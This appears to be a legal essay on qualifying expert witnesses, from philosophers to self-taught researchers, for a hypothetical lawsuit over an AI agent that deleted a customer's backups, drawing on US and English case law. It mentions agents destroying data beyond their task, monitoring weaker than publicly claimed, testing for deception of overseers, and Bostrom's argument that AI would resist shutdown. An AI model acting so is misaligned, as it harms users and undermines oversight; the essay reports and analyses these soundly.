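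Practical experience can also be the wrong kind for answering questions about likelihood. Law.com's *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025) reports that the one witness Kuhl excluded was a licensed clinical psychologist in Denmark who specialised in adolescents. She had done no research and gave no methodology, and Kuhl wrote that her opinion went beyond the expertise needed to diagnose an individual patient. Similarly, an engineer who repairs faulty agents one at a time may be very good at finding what went wrong without knowing how often it goes wrong among all the agents in use.

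The excluded witness had a licence, while Béjar, with a mathematics degree and a career in industry, did not need one.

### What a laboratory researcher may reveal

A confidentiality agreement can stop a qualified researcher from showing that she is qualified. Under the federal rules, an expert hired for a case must disclose the facts or data she considered. If she writes that three developers ran the missing test but says she cannot name them or describe how she knows, the other side cannot check the claim, and the judge may treat it as an unsupported assertion.

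Judges can order the parties to keep trade secrets within a small group of lawyers and experts. Baker and Hobart note that the civil rules clearly authorise this, and are sceptical of litigants who say they cannot show an algorithm even to the court. English judges can restrict access to documents in much the same way.

These orders work best for the defendant's secrets. The secrets the researcher knows belong to her employer, which is not a party to the lawsuit and may not want to help. If she volunteers them, her employer could sue her. A subpoena gives her better protection, because a private agreement generally does not excuse a witness from obeying one. But under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, her employer can ask the judge to block or limit a subpoena that would expose trade secrets. The rule also protects experts whom neither side has hired from having to give certain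 opinions.

The customer's lawyer might do better to ask the competitor for a single document listing its release tests, under an order that limits who may read it, and then ask the researcher to explain it. She could also rely on whatever her employer has published and use her experience to tell the court what it means in practice.

Former employees should keep their records too. In a separate federal case brought by state attorneys general, Meta tried to stop Béjar from testifying because he had deleted Signal messages. The Daily Journal's *Whistleblower can testify at social media addiction trial despite deleted Signal messages* reports that Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge who ruled on Stuart Russell, let Béjar testify. She warned that the deletions could still lead to an instruction allowing jurors to draw an unfavourable conclusion from them. The decision concerned lost evidence, not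 his qualifications, but a researcher who leaves a laboratory and deletes her old chats could face the same problem.

A current employee of the defendant or of a rival has an interest in the outcome. Courts usually leave that interest to cross-examination or treat it as affecting the weight of the testimony.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In late 2026 a third group, outside evaluators, began to learn how laboratories prepare their models. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, access much like an employee's. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI described similar agreements with METR and three other assessors: Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems;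 and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings.

These evaluators could be unusually well qualified on question (b), because they can compare what a developer publishes with what it does. METR has access to two of the leading companies. In *Kent v Apple* the tribunal accepted that a consultant might qualify by describing patterns across many assignments, and an evaluator with a few years of this work would fit that description. An evaluator might also answer many of the questions in the judges' guide about a particular system without having worked for its developer.

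The evaluators have little experience so far. One who arrived in October 2026 did not see how developers tested agents in 2025, and the court would want to know what counted as careful testing when the defendant released its agent. The evaluators may also have studied different risks from the one in dispute. Someone who spends a year testing whether a model could help build a weapon or would deceive its overseers may never look at how the company tests for accidental deletion of a customer's files.

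The companies also control some of what the evaluators may publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Information that companies withhold can affect the conclusion. In October METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR broadly agreed, but examples it could not include in the public version led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A professor who read only the published review would know of METR's doubt but could not examine the examples behind it.

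A court could order an evaluator to testify despite limits on what the evaluator may publish, subject to the same objections about trade secrets and unwilling experts that the researcher's employer could raise. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. American bank regulators treat what their examiners learn as confidential, and examiners normally need their agency's permission to testify about it. A nonprofit has no such legal protection, but laboratories might stop letting in evaluators who expected to testify against them.

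The customer may not need the evaluator in person. If an evaluator has given the defendant an unredacted report on how the defendant tests its agents, the customer can ask the court to order the defendant to produce the report. The professor can then read what METR or Apollo saw.

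## Philosophers as witnesses

Philosophers wrote some of the arguments that AI safety started from. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that an AI pursuing almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and to stop people switching it off, since both would help it succeed. Joe Carlsmith later split the case for an AI catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied them. Other philosophers ask how cautious a developer has to be when nobody can calculate the risk. A few philosophers have joined AI companies, including Amanda Askell, who has a doctorate in philosophy and has led work at Anthropic on how its Claude models should behave.

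Suppose the customer in the deleted-records case wants to call a philosopher who has written about AI agents for ten years but has never trained a model. She has a doctorate and a university post, so the developer's lawyer will probably not succeed by attacking her credentials. He will do better to question what she can add, because her opinion has to help the jury with a question in the case, and jurors may feel able to decide for themselves what a company ought to have done.

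### Three things a philosopher could say

Delgado and McAllen (1982), in *The Moralist as Expert Witness*, divided the testimony of moral experts into three kinds, which they called metaethical, descriptive and normative. Adapted to AI safety, they are:

- analysis of concepts, such as what it means to say that an agent "pursued a goal", and whether that implies it meant any harm
- description of what people in the field believe and why, such as when researchers began to warn that agents might misread instructions
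- opinion on what the defendant ought to have done

Delgado and McAllen considered the last kind the most problematic and concluded that courts should hear moral experts only in certain situations. The best-known philosophers to testify in American courts, however, spoke about science rather than ethics.

### Michael Ruse and the definition of science

In 1981 Arkansas passed a law requiring schools that taught evolution to give "balanced treatment" to creation science. Opponents sued, saying the law promoted religion in breach of the US Constitution. The trial in *McLean v. Arkansas* ran from 7 to 17 December 1981, and Judge William Overton decided the case without a jury (ruling printed in Education Week, 1982).

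In *McLean v. Arkansas*, the plaintiffs offered Michael Ruse, a professor at the University of Guelph in Ontario, as an expert in the philosophy and history of science. The state's lawyer had no objection, according to the transcript in the McLean v. Arkansas Documentation Project's *Testimony of Dr. Michael Ruse*. Because the state didn't contest his qualifications, the case is weak authority on whether a philosopher qualifies as an expert.

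Ruse testified that science explains events by natural laws, tests its claims against the world, and holds its conclusions tentatively. He added that some conceivable evidence must be able to count against a scientific theory. Evolution would be in doubt, for example, if mammals appeared in very old rocks, vanished for billions of years, and then reappeared. When asked, he said that science has no single definition.

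In *McLean v. Arkansas Board of Education*, Judge Overton (1982) struck down Arkansas's creation-science law. Relying largely on the testimony of the philosopher Michael Ruse, he listed five "essential characteristics" of science: it is guided by natural law, it explains things by reference to natural law, it can be tested, its conclusions are tentative, and evidence could in principle prove it false.

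Larry Laudan, another philosopher of science, thought that creation science was wrong but that Overton had given a bad reason for saying so. Graham Oppy's *Creationism on Trial* sets out his objections:

- Creationists make many claims that people can test, such as the age of the earth. Scientists have tested them, and they failed.
- Being tentative is a virtue of people, not of theories, and creationists had in fact changed their views over the years.
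- Scientists often establish that something happens long before they find a law to explain it.

Laudan called the ruling a hollow victory that perpetuated "a false stereotype of what science is and how it works". Ruse replied that showing creation science to be weak science would not have been enough. The Constitution does not stop a state from teaching weak science, so the plaintiffs wanted to show that creation science was not science at all.

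Oppy thinks that the two sides were talking past each other, because the judge used "science" to mean good, well-established science, without intending a strict definition. The ruling would also have stood without the five characteristics, because Overton found separately that the law had a religious purpose and would entangle the state with religion. This seems right about the result. But Laudan's complaint still matters to anyone choosing an expert, because Ruse had told the judge that philosophers would generally agree with him on the main point, and Laudan, a prominent philosopher, disagreed with how the judge used it.

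The same thing could happen with "alignment", the usual word for making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Philosophers and engineers define it in several ways. A judge who heard only one definition might write it into a ruling, and lawyers would then quote it for years.

### Barbara Forrest and Robert Pennock in Dover

In 2004 the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, told biology teachers to read out a statement presenting intelligent design, the idea that living things show signs of a designer, as an alternative to evolution. Parents sued, and Judge John E. Jones III, also sitting without a jury, ruled in *Kitzmiller v. Dover* in 2005 that intelligent design was religion and not science. Philosophers testified on both sides, Robert Pennock and Barbara Forrest for the parents and Steve Fuller, who held a doctorate in the history and philosophy of science, for the school district.

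Pennock, a philosopher at Michigan State University, had learned from the Arkansas case. In *Can't philosophers tell the difference between science and religion?*, Pennock (2009) recalls advising the parents' lawyers to avoid Ruse's five criteria, because nobody needed a complete definition of science. They needed only the ground rule that scientists look for natural explanations of natural events. Intelligent design broke that rule by appealing to the supernatural. Pennock calls this a "ballpark" distinction. The judge could use it without settling an old dispute in philosophy, and it left the other side less to attack.

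The school district fought much harder over Forrest, a philosophy professor at Southeastern Louisiana University. NCSE's *Pretrial Motions in limine* records that the district asked the judge to exclude her before the trial. The transcript in The Talk.Origins Archive's *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* shows the district's lawyer, Robert Muise, questioning her about the limits of her expertise. Forrest, who was not a philosopher of science, agreed that she was not a scientist, a mathematician or an expert in religion.

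But she had studied the intelligent design movement for about eight years, and Oxford University Press had published a book she wrote on it with a scientist. She had spent three and a half years on the research, reading the movement's articles, speeches, interviews and conference papers.

Muise argued that the case was about whether intelligent design was science, and that Forrest could not address its scientific claims. Judge Jones answered that intelligent design's religious roots were also at issue and asked why she was not competent to discuss those. Muise then objected that nobody on the school board had heard of the strategy document she relied on. In the exchange preserved by The Talk.Origins Archive, Jones told him he was "morphing your qualifications argument into a relevancy argument". He admitted Forrest as an expert on the history and nature of the movement and on methodological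 naturalism, the rule that science uses only natural explanations. Muise could still object to particular parts of her evidence. When her own lawyer asked her what the Supreme Court had decided in an earlier creationism case, Jones stopped her from answering.

Forrest's work was closer to history than to most philosophy. Her second report dealt with *Of Pandas and People*, the textbook recommended to Dover's pupils, and drew on the publisher's files, which the parents' lawyers had obtained by subpoena. Documents at the trial showed that the textbook's drafts switched from "creation" to "design" soon after the Supreme Court ruled against teaching creation science in 1987. The other side could check that evidence against the drafts.

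A philosopher who had read everything published on how AI agents misinterpret instructions could follow Forrest's example. She should expect the same questions about what she is not, and answer by saying what she has studied and how.

Ruse and Pennock testified about whether something counts as science, which is a question philosophers work on and one that both judges decided to answer. A philosopher testifying about AI will seldom have that advantage, because the disputed questions in a negligence case are mostly about what happened and how careful the defendant was.

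### Rezulin: when experts call a company unethical

Warner-Lambert withdrew its diabetes drug Rezulin in 2000 after reports of liver failure. Patients sued the company, and four of their experts were prepared to testify that it had acted unethically, especially in how it ran its clinical trials and presented the results. The experts were physicians and scientists, not philosophers. Kaplan (2004), in *In Re Rezulin Products Liability Litigation*, excluded all of these opinions for three reasons.

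The first was reliability. Three of the four experts had admitted they were giving personal, subjective views. The patients' lawyers argued that the testimony established an industry standard, but Kaplan thought it amounted to saying that research sponsors should be honest, which was too vague to help anyone decide the case. The lawyers also argued that one could call any expert's opinion personal. Kaplan replied that letting experts offer purely subjective views would "border on the absurd".

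Kaplan also found the ethics testimony irrelevant, because the case was about whether Warner-Lambert had broken its legal duties. The company might have to answer for ethical lapses "in the court of public opinion, or before a divine authority", but not in this lawsuit. Finally, he feared that testimony about ethics would lead jurors to decide the case on the wrong basis.

A philosopher might escape the first objection, since much of her training is in supporting moral judgements with reasons other than personal feeling. The other two objections would apply to her as much as to a doctor. Kaplan also excluded opinions about the company's motives and one expert's suggestion that its conduct might amount to negligence. A philosopher should therefore avoid telling a jury that the AI developer put profit before safety or was careless.

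In an earlier case, *In re Diet Drugs*, Bechtle (2001) excluded John La Puma, a doctor and clinical ethicist who was to testify that the drugs' manufacturer had failed to give proper warnings. Bechtle did so partly because anyone who could read English could apply the codes of conduct La Puma was relying on. Giles Scofield, a lawyer and critic of ethicists' testimony, reported the ruling in a letter printed with Spielman's *Test of Admissibility Should Be Framed Another Way* (2001).

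Scofield's letter also describes *Hall v. Anwar* (2000), in which a Florida appeal court held that a medical ethicist should not have testified in a malpractice case, although the error made no difference to the result. The standard of care was that of a health care provider, "not that owed by an ethicist". The ethicist had touched on the problems of living in a post-Kantian world, and the court was not surprised that the lawyers on both sides ignored his testimony in their closing arguments.

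Dropping the word "ethical" may not help. In a case against Bayer, the plaintiffs said their expert, Dr Eisenberg, had not really called the company unethical. Drug and Device Law Blog (2010), which is written from the drug industry's side, reports that the court looked at the substance of his opinion, found that he was saying what Bayer should have done to comply with principles of drug safety, and followed *Rezulin*. This reasoning could be a problem for other AI witnesses too. An engineer who says the developer "should have" run the missing test needs to connect that opinion to engineering practice or to evidence about what the test catches.

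### The argument over ethics experts

Courts have also accepted ethicists as expert witnesses. The most useful example for AI safety is *Wetherill v. University of Chicago* (1983). Two women said the university had given their mothers the drug DES during pregnancy as part of an experiment, without the mothers' knowledge or consent. They called an ethics professor to testify about what researchers at the time should have disclosed. The university objected that he was too young to have seen those practices himself and was not a licensed physician.

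Spielman and Agich (1999) explain in *The Future of Bioethics Testimony* that the court rejected both objections. Experts may learn from other people's work, and this professor taught ethics in a department of internal medicine, sat on a committee that reviewed research on human subjects, and had published widely. The judge found him better suited than most physicians to discuss sources of disclosure standards other than hospital practice. The decision is encouraging for a philosopher with no engineering background. But the professor could point to ethical practices that prevailed at the time, whereas most of the Rezulin experts had only their own views.

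A scientist can also lack the expertise to testify about ethics. In *Davis v. Davis* (1992), a dispute between a divorced couple over seven frozen embryos, Tennessee's supreme court criticised a trial judge for relying on a geneticist who had no expertise in medical ethics. A machine-learning professor who testifies about moral responsibility could face the same criticism.

Critics doubt that anyone is an expert in morality the way a surgeon is an expert in surgery. Ethicists disagree deeply, no experiment settles their disputes, and choosing a few people to speak on morality seems undemocratic. Ronald Suter, whom Spielman and Agich quote, imagined a Buddhist monk and three well-known advice-givers offering conflicting moral advice, and thought there would be no way to rank them. After testifying in a 1991 case involving Jack Kevorkian, the doctor who helped patients die, the bioethicist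 Arthur Caplan argued that bioethicists should not testify as experts. Kevorkian's lawyer had attacked his credentials for nearly an hour. The judge then held up Caplan's CV and "pronounced herself impressed with its bulk", and a prosecutor mentioned that another court had already accepted him.

Spielman and Agich reject some critics' proposal to admit the first two kinds of philosophical testimony and ban the third. They point out that ethicists do not separate facts from values neatly in their daily work, and that the Supreme Court told judges in *Kumho Tire* to examine the particular opinion and not to sort experts into broad categories. They would have judges ask how the witness reached the opinion, and exclude testimony that conflicts with the law or only restates it. Spielman later called the three labels "an evidentiary dead end", because American courts had never used them to decide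 admissibility and a carelessly researched description could be as unreliable as a moral opinion.

Spielman is right that the labels are not a legal test, but they still predict fairly well which opinions will have trouble in court. Disagreement among philosophers is the weaker objection to their testimony, since courts hear from economists who disagree. The stronger objection is that jurors can weigh a moral argument themselves once someone has explained the facts. *Is there any Indication for Ethics Evidence?* (2021) supports some ethics testimony, but even it says that the use of such testimony "should remain problematic".

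### What a philosopher could add about the deleted records

Without experiments, a philosopher can offer little on question (a), what made the model delete the backups. She might still help jurors interpret the agent's own account of what it did. After the DataTalks.Club incident, a headline said the agent had admitted to violating its guardrails, and jurors might take similar text from the customer's agent as a confession. A philosopher could explain that a system can produce the words "I ignored my instructions" without having knowingly ignored anything. But whether the words reflect what happened inside the model is a technical question, so a judge might reasonably prefer to hear the whole explanation from the machine-learning professor.

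She has more to add on question (c), how likely the harm looked beforehand. Suppose the developer says that nobody could have expected an agent to damage things it was not asked to touch. The philosopher could trace how researchers had already discussed this risk. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), for example, described a robot that knocks over a vase because it is in the way of the robot's task. This would be testimony of Forrest's kind, and the customer need not prove that the developer had read the paper, because the question is what a reasonable developer would have known. The developer could answer that a warning about robots and vases is too general to make this accident foreseeable. Her testimony would be stronger if she could also show how later work applied the idea to agents with access to files.

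She would struggle most on question (b), what a careful developer would have done. One possible opening is a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which a defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. If the missing test cost $40,000 and would have removed a 1 in 200 chance of a $10 million loss, the expected loss is $50,000 and a careful developer would have run it. A philosopher who works on decisions under uncertainty could explain this calculation, and why the answer may change if nobody knows whether the chance is 1 in 200 or 1 in 2,000. At 1 in 2,000 the expected loss falls to $5,000, and the formula no longer favours the test.

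However, the figures would have to come from other witnesses, and an economist or engineer could do the arithmetic. If the philosopher said that developers should take extra care over losses nobody can reverse, she would be making a moral argument, which the customer's lawyer can make in closing without calling her. Carlsmith's six premises would not help here either, since they concern a catastrophe for humanity. He did adopt his probabilities as his own, whereas Russell did not adopt the extinction estimates that the court in *Musk v. Altman* kept from the jury.

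By contrast, a philosopher who has worked at an AI company may be able to testify from experience, as the former release manager would. If she helped write her employer's rules on when a model should stop and ask before an irreversible action, she could describe those rules, why the company adopted them, and how it checked that the model followed them. Her doctorate would hardly matter for this testimony, which her confidentiality agreement might restrict.

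### In an English court

An English judge would give very little weight to a philosopher's opinion that the developer acted carelessly, even if it was admissible. A party would also find it hard to get permission to call her. Most judges would think they could follow an argument about meaning or fairness without help, so she might fail the first question in *Bonython*. A barrister can also put a philosopher's argument to the judge without calling a philosopher, which makes it hard to show that her evidence is reasonably required.

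Judges have been wary of moral authority even in cases that raise hard moral questions. In 2000 the Court of Appeal had to decide whether surgeons could separate conjoined twins when the operation would kill the weaker one. Lord Justice Ward said that "this court is a court of law, not of morals". The court accepted written submissions from the Archbishop of Westminster, but as argument from an outside party, not as expert evidence.

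Philosophers also seem to testify as expert witnesses less often in England than in the United States. Times Higher Education's *Big wheels of justice* found no British equivalent of Martha Nussbaum or Robert George in one register of experts. In 1993, these two American philosophers testified on opposite sides of a Colorado case about gay rights.

Her best chance in England would be a report on what researchers had written about destructive agents before the release date, a subject on which the judge might well need help. The customer would have to show that she had studied that literature with enough rigour, and that the machine-learning professor could not cover it at less cost. If the judge allowed the report, it would have to set out the range of opinion as well as her own. A similar rule in Arkansas would have obliged Ruse to tell Overton how philosophers such as Laudan disagreed with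 Ruse's view.

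## Self-taught researchers as witnesses

A self-taught researcher may have no relevant diploma to show the court, while a philosopher who has never trained a model can at least show a doctorate.

### How many researchers lack the usual degrees

The best figures on researchers' degrees come from the programmes that train them, such as MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* breaks down its applicants by education. In the cohort before summer 2026, which drew 1,296 completed applications, 28% were at doctoral level, 36% had a master's degree, 35% had a bachelor's, and 2% had no college education.

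Researchers without a doctorate are therefore common in this field, but those without any degree are rare (2% of that cohort, or about 26 people). A self-taught witness will probably have a degree in another subject. The figures give the level of each degree but not its subject, so they cannot show how many applicants lacked a relevant one.

Applicants are not yet researchers, but people who had been through the programme looked similar. In a 2024 survey, *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 40% of respondents had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40% a master's and 20% a doctorate. About 29% were doing alignment research independently and may have had no employer to vouch for them.

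MATS applicants may be becoming better credentialed. Over four cohorts, the doctoral share rose from 20% to 28% and the bachelor's share fell from 44% to 35%. MATS's table does not support its summary, which describes the opposite trend. The shares for summer 2026 add up to only 75%, so they don't help settle the question.

Fellowships have become a common way for people without a research degree to enter the field. For autumn 2026, MATS (2026) offered ten weeks of funded research under mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere, with $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 for computing. About 2,200 people had applied for roughly 120 places that summer. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 what they had gained, 32 mentioned research or technical skill and 30 mentioned a stronger CV. The survey was voluntary and attracted mostly successful alumni, but it suggests that a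 fellowship already works partly as a credential. A judge could easily confirm that a witness had held one, but it would show only that a mentor thought her promising, not that she knows why agents delete files.

Some of the field's most influential people lack the usual degrees. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who pioneered the study of what happens inside neural networks, has no university degree. Neel Nanda, who leads a team working on the same subject at Google DeepMind, has a bachelor's degree in mathematics but no doctorate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who attended neither high school nor university, co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and wrote many of the early arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic. A court would have plenty of published work to judge any of them by, but most self-taught witnesses will be much less well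 known.

### What can take the place of a diploma

For a self-taught researcher, published results that other people have reproduced are the best substitute for credentials, because the court can check them without trusting the witness. If the researcher tested a released model and published her instructions, code and logs, the other side's expert can repeat the work. A reproduction by a friend running the same code is weaker evidence, since any mistake in the code would affect both results. Reproduction may also become impossible once a developer withdraws the model.

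MATS (2026) analysed its own selection of fellows and found that an applicant's publication record was the most consistent signal across cohorts. Scores on a standard coding test predicted admission but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings, perhaps partly because few low scorers were admitted. The whole application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. The ratings were largely a single overall impression, so they are an imperfect measure of ability. Still, it was hard for people who know the field and read applications professionally to identify the best researchers on paper, and it will be no easier for a judge.

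A widely used tool is nearly as easy to check. Nanda created TransformerLens, a software library that many researchers use to examine language models, and anyone can look up the papers that rely on it. The public record of changes to a program usually shows who wrote which part, which matters because a witness may have had the idea for a tool and left the programming to others. But popularity shows only that people find the tool useful. The maker of a popular testing program may understand it very well and still misread its results on the customer's system.

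A contract can easily confirm that a witness worked for an AI company or a government, but the value of that work as evidence of expertise depends on the details. If a laboratory paid her to attack its new agent for three weeks and then changed the agent because of her report, it evidently took her seriously. It is different if she was one of 500 members of the public who were given free access and called "external testers", because the laboratory did not choose any of them for their skill. The witness should be able to produce her report, or at least a letter describing it, and should expect questions about who paid her.

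Reviewing other people's papers is weaker evidence of expertise. A conference can confirm that the witness was a reviewer, but the reviews themselves are often anonymous or confidential, so the judge may never see whether they were any good. The large machine-learning conferences also need thousands of reviewers and recruit many students.

A record of predictions could be excellent evidence of a researcher's judgement, but it usually contains too few predictions to be useful. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a researcher with a doctorate in computer science, compared their estimates of whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance above 16% and Christiano put it at 8%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given the event about twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result favours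 him by a factor of about two, which is weak evidence of anyone's judgement. Fifty dated forecasts would be far more useful. If a researcher gave each of 50 events a 10% chance, about five should have happened. The judge would need the complete list, because anyone can look prescient by showing only the successes.

### American courts: the inventor and the security consultant

The American case closest to that of a self-taught AI researcher is *523 IP LLC v. CureMD.Com*, which a federal court in New York decided in 2014. Joseph Sameh had patented a way of forwarding patients' messages to doctors, and his company accused CureMD of infringing the patent with its software. Sameh appeared as the company's expert. He had attended a community college from 1969 to 1972 without earning a degree, and had then managed medical practices and run a telephone answering service for doctors. He said he had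 learned computing "both through courses as well as self taught".

The judge found that Sameh's some thirty years in the business qualified him to testify about how doctors and patients communicate, but not about programming or software engineering. His courses were forty years old, and he had never explained what he had taught himself or how. When he set up a company to use his own invention, he hired programmers to build the software. Of the 27 publications he listed, about eight concerned web messaging, and all but one of those were posts on his own website.

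Sameh failed because he asked the court to take his word for what he knew. The judge did not hold that teaching oneself is an inferior way to learn, or that blog posts are worthless. A self-taught AI researcher can avoid Sameh's mistake by bringing a dated account of what she studied, what she built and who used it. It also helps that her learning is recent.

In *State v. Cooper*, a North Carolina murder case, an appeal court accepted an expert witness who lacked formal training. A jury convicted Brad Cooper in 2011 of strangling his wife. Files on his laptop indicated that, the day before she disappeared, someone had used Google Maps to zoom in on the place where her body was later found. Cooper's expert, Jay Ward, wanted to testify that someone had planted the files. Ward had about fifteen years' experience and several certificates in computer security, but he had no formal training in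 forensic software and had done only two forensic examinations. The trial judge let him testify about how easily someone could plant files on such a computer, but did not let him say that anyone had planted these files.

The appeal court called this a mistake serious enough to overturn the conviction (Smith, *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*) and ordered a new trial (Associated Press, *NC Appeals Court*, 2013). The court distinguished between recovering data and interpreting it. Ward may not have been qualified to extract files from a hard drive, but he had checked hundreds of computers for tampering and routinely examined files of this type, so he could interpret the ones the FBI had extracted.

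An AI researcher could use the same distinction. If the developer's lawyer attacks her software for recording an agent's actions, she can offer to work from the developer's own logs. The case has limits as authority because North Carolina was then applying a looser test than *Daubert*, and the appeal judges gave weight to a defendant's constitutional right to call witnesses, which a company suing over lost records does not have. Cooper pleaded guilty to second-degree murder in 2014, which casts doubt on Ward's theory about the files but does not affect whether Ward was qualified to offer it.

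An unrelated degree does not seem to count heavily against a witness. In *Strictly F/X L.L.C. v. Pyrotecnico Fireworks, Inc.* (W.D. Pa. 2022), one side objected that a computer forensics witness had degrees in English and philosophy and no formal forensic training. The court said this did not settle whether he was qualified. It was also unpersuaded by the objection that he had never testified, since he had worked as a consultant on several trade-secret cases.

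### English courts: the bank's helpdesk manager

English courts accepted a self-taught handwriting expert in *Silverlock* in 1894, and have treated computing much the same way. *Computer Expert Witness?* (2006), from the Society for Computers and Law, reproduces the main passages of *R v Stubbs*. Paul Stubbs reset passwords for customers of HSBC's online banking system, and prosecutors said he had helped to steal more than £11 million by resetting some without authority. Their witness on the system was Richard Roddy, an HSBC manager who had left a computer science degree after two years and then spent seven years supporting the bank's online products. He was not a programmer, but he told the court, "I'm good on how the system worked in practice".

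Roddy noticed that the fraudulent transactions had the same session number as Stubbs's legitimate work just before and after them. This suggested that one person at one terminal had done everything. He put the chance of the system reusing a number on the same day at 1 in 100,000. The defence then showed that the system had reused numbers three times the day before. Roddy could not explain this, and conceded that a number did not reliably identify a single session.

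The Court of Appeal held that he was still an expert on how the system operated. It left the jury to weigh the gaps in his knowledge and his employment by the victim of the fraud. LCCSA's *[2006] EWCA Crim 2312* (2006) notes that the conviction stood because the jury had heard clearly about the witness's limitations.

The decision is generous. Roddy knew what the system normally did, but the prosecution needed a probability that depended on how its designers had programmed it, and he gave one without knowing that. Someone who has watched an AI agent perform thousands of tasks could easily make the same mistake by giving odds on something she has never measured. SCL also found it surprising that the court accepted Roddy's conclusions when the defence's acknowledged computer expert, Michael Turner, had felt unable to draw any. Turner had complained that nobody had preserved Stubbs's workstation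 or the 2002 version of the system. The customer in the deleted-records case should preserve its own systems and ask the developer early to keep the version of the model that did the damage.

Turner later reviewed several civil cases in SCL's *Recent Developments affecting IT Expert Witnesses* (2010). In a dispute between BSkyB and a supplier, the judge declined to reject an IT expert after a sweeping attack on him, and preferred to assess what each expert knew about each issue. In *SAS Institute v World Programming*, the judge held that an expert did not need previous experience of the claimant's software. That should help a researcher who has tested many agents but never used the defendant's before the lawsuit.

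### The expert who invented a degree

Jim Bates was one of the founders of computer forensics in Britain. He made his name in 1989 by analysing the AIDS Trojan, an early piece of malicious software, and then lectured to police officers and worked on major cases, according to iTnews' *Convicted forensics expert defends record*. He also falsely told courts that he had a degree in electronic engineering. In March 2008 a jury found him guilty of perjury and of making four false witness statements. He received six months in prison, suspended for two years, according to *Experts qualifications perjury and mistakes*, a note by the law firm CMS.

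Bates probably had not needed the degree. *Jim Bates sentenced for making false written witness statements and perjury* (2008), a press report reposted by TechTaxi, quotes the sentencing judge as saying that Bates was "no charlatan" and that his experience was enough to justify his status. Some self-taught witnesses will be tempted to describe a ten-week fellowship as "postgraduate study", or a free trial of a model as "work with" its developer. An opposing lawyer can check either claim with one email, and a witness caught exaggerating loses the credibility that her real work would have earned.

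Two years later Bates testified in the Court of Appeal case *O'Shea v R* (2010). Anthony O'Shea had been convicted of offences involving child abuse images after a website recorded payments in his name. He said a fraudster had used his details. The site's records showed that the visitor had connected through O'Shea's internet provider, and Bates testified that someone could have faked that connection. But he could not explain how the fraudster would then have received the site's pages, which the site would have sent to the address it had recorded.

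The judges rejected the opinion as "mere assertion, unsupported by any published or other material or any reasoning". They were applying the strict test for new evidence on appeal, and they also counted his perjury against him. But an expert with a real engineering degree who could not say where the pages went would have done little better. The court examined the reasoning, and a self-taught witness can prepare for that as well as anyone.

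### A tester with results to show

Suppose the customer in the deleted-records case proposes as an expert witness a woman who studied music and has spent four years testing released AI agents. She buys access as any customer would, gives each agent ordinary office tasks in a mock company, and publishes the logs. Two university groups have reproduced her main results. One developer paid her to test an agent before release.

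She should qualify in either country on question (a), what made the model delete the records. Rerunning the agent under changed conditions is work she does every week, and the court can compare her methods in the case with the ones she published before it. Suppose the agent destroys the backups in 30 of 100 runs with the customer's instruction, and in none of 100 runs when the instruction says "merge" instead of "remove". She can say that the wording made a large difference, but she should not say that the new wording is safe. An event that never occurs in *n* independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n* (at the usual 95% confidence level), which here is 3%.

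She must also avoid Roddy's mistake. Her experiments show which conditions lead to deletion, but not what happens inside the model. If the developer says the fault came from a particular stage of training, she will need help from the machine-learning professor or the developer's records.

Question (b), what careful developers did, is harder for her, because she has seen inside only one company, and only briefly. She knows less than the former release manager about which tests engineers drop under pressure. But she can testify that a version of the missing test was publicly available eight months before the defendant released its agent, that it took an afternoon and cost $300 to run, and that several developers reported using it. She can also describe what her client asked her to test.

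This evidence shows what a developer could easily have done, and *The T.J. Hooper* shows that a court can require a precaution even where most of an industry neglects it. A judge would probably find her qualified to give this evidence, but might stop her from testifying about what companies generally do internally. The developer's best reply is that outsiders test finished products and know little about how a company decides which tests are worth running. The developer can fairly raise this in cross-examination, and the customer can respond by also calling the release manager.

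### An essayist with a reputation

The customer's other candidate has no degree and has written about the dangers of AI for fifteen years. Many engineers at AI companies read his essays, and some say they entered the field because of him. He has debated professors and advised politicians, but he has never run a controlled test of an agent.

He would probably fail on question (a). He can explain why an agent might delete things it should have kept, just as Sameh could explain what his own invention was meant to do, but neither could show how the other side's software worked. On question (b), he could read the developers' published policies to the jury, but jurors can read them for themselves, and he has no experience that would help anyone interpret them. His fame does not help, because having many readers shows only that people find an argument interesting or persuasive, and a judge cannot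 treat that as evidence about release testing.

The essayist has his best chance on question (c), how likely the harm looked beforehand. An expert who starts work after an accident knows what happened and will find it hard to ignore that when estimating how predictable it was. The essayist wrote before the accident. If his essay, published two years earlier, described an office agent that is told to tidy a database and destroys the only copy, the date proves that at least one person foresaw this kind of harm. If engineers at several developers discussed the essay at the time, the defendant will struggle to argue that no reasonable developer could have thought of it. A new technology may have no accident statistics, so people who had already thought carefully about how it might fail are among the court's few sources.

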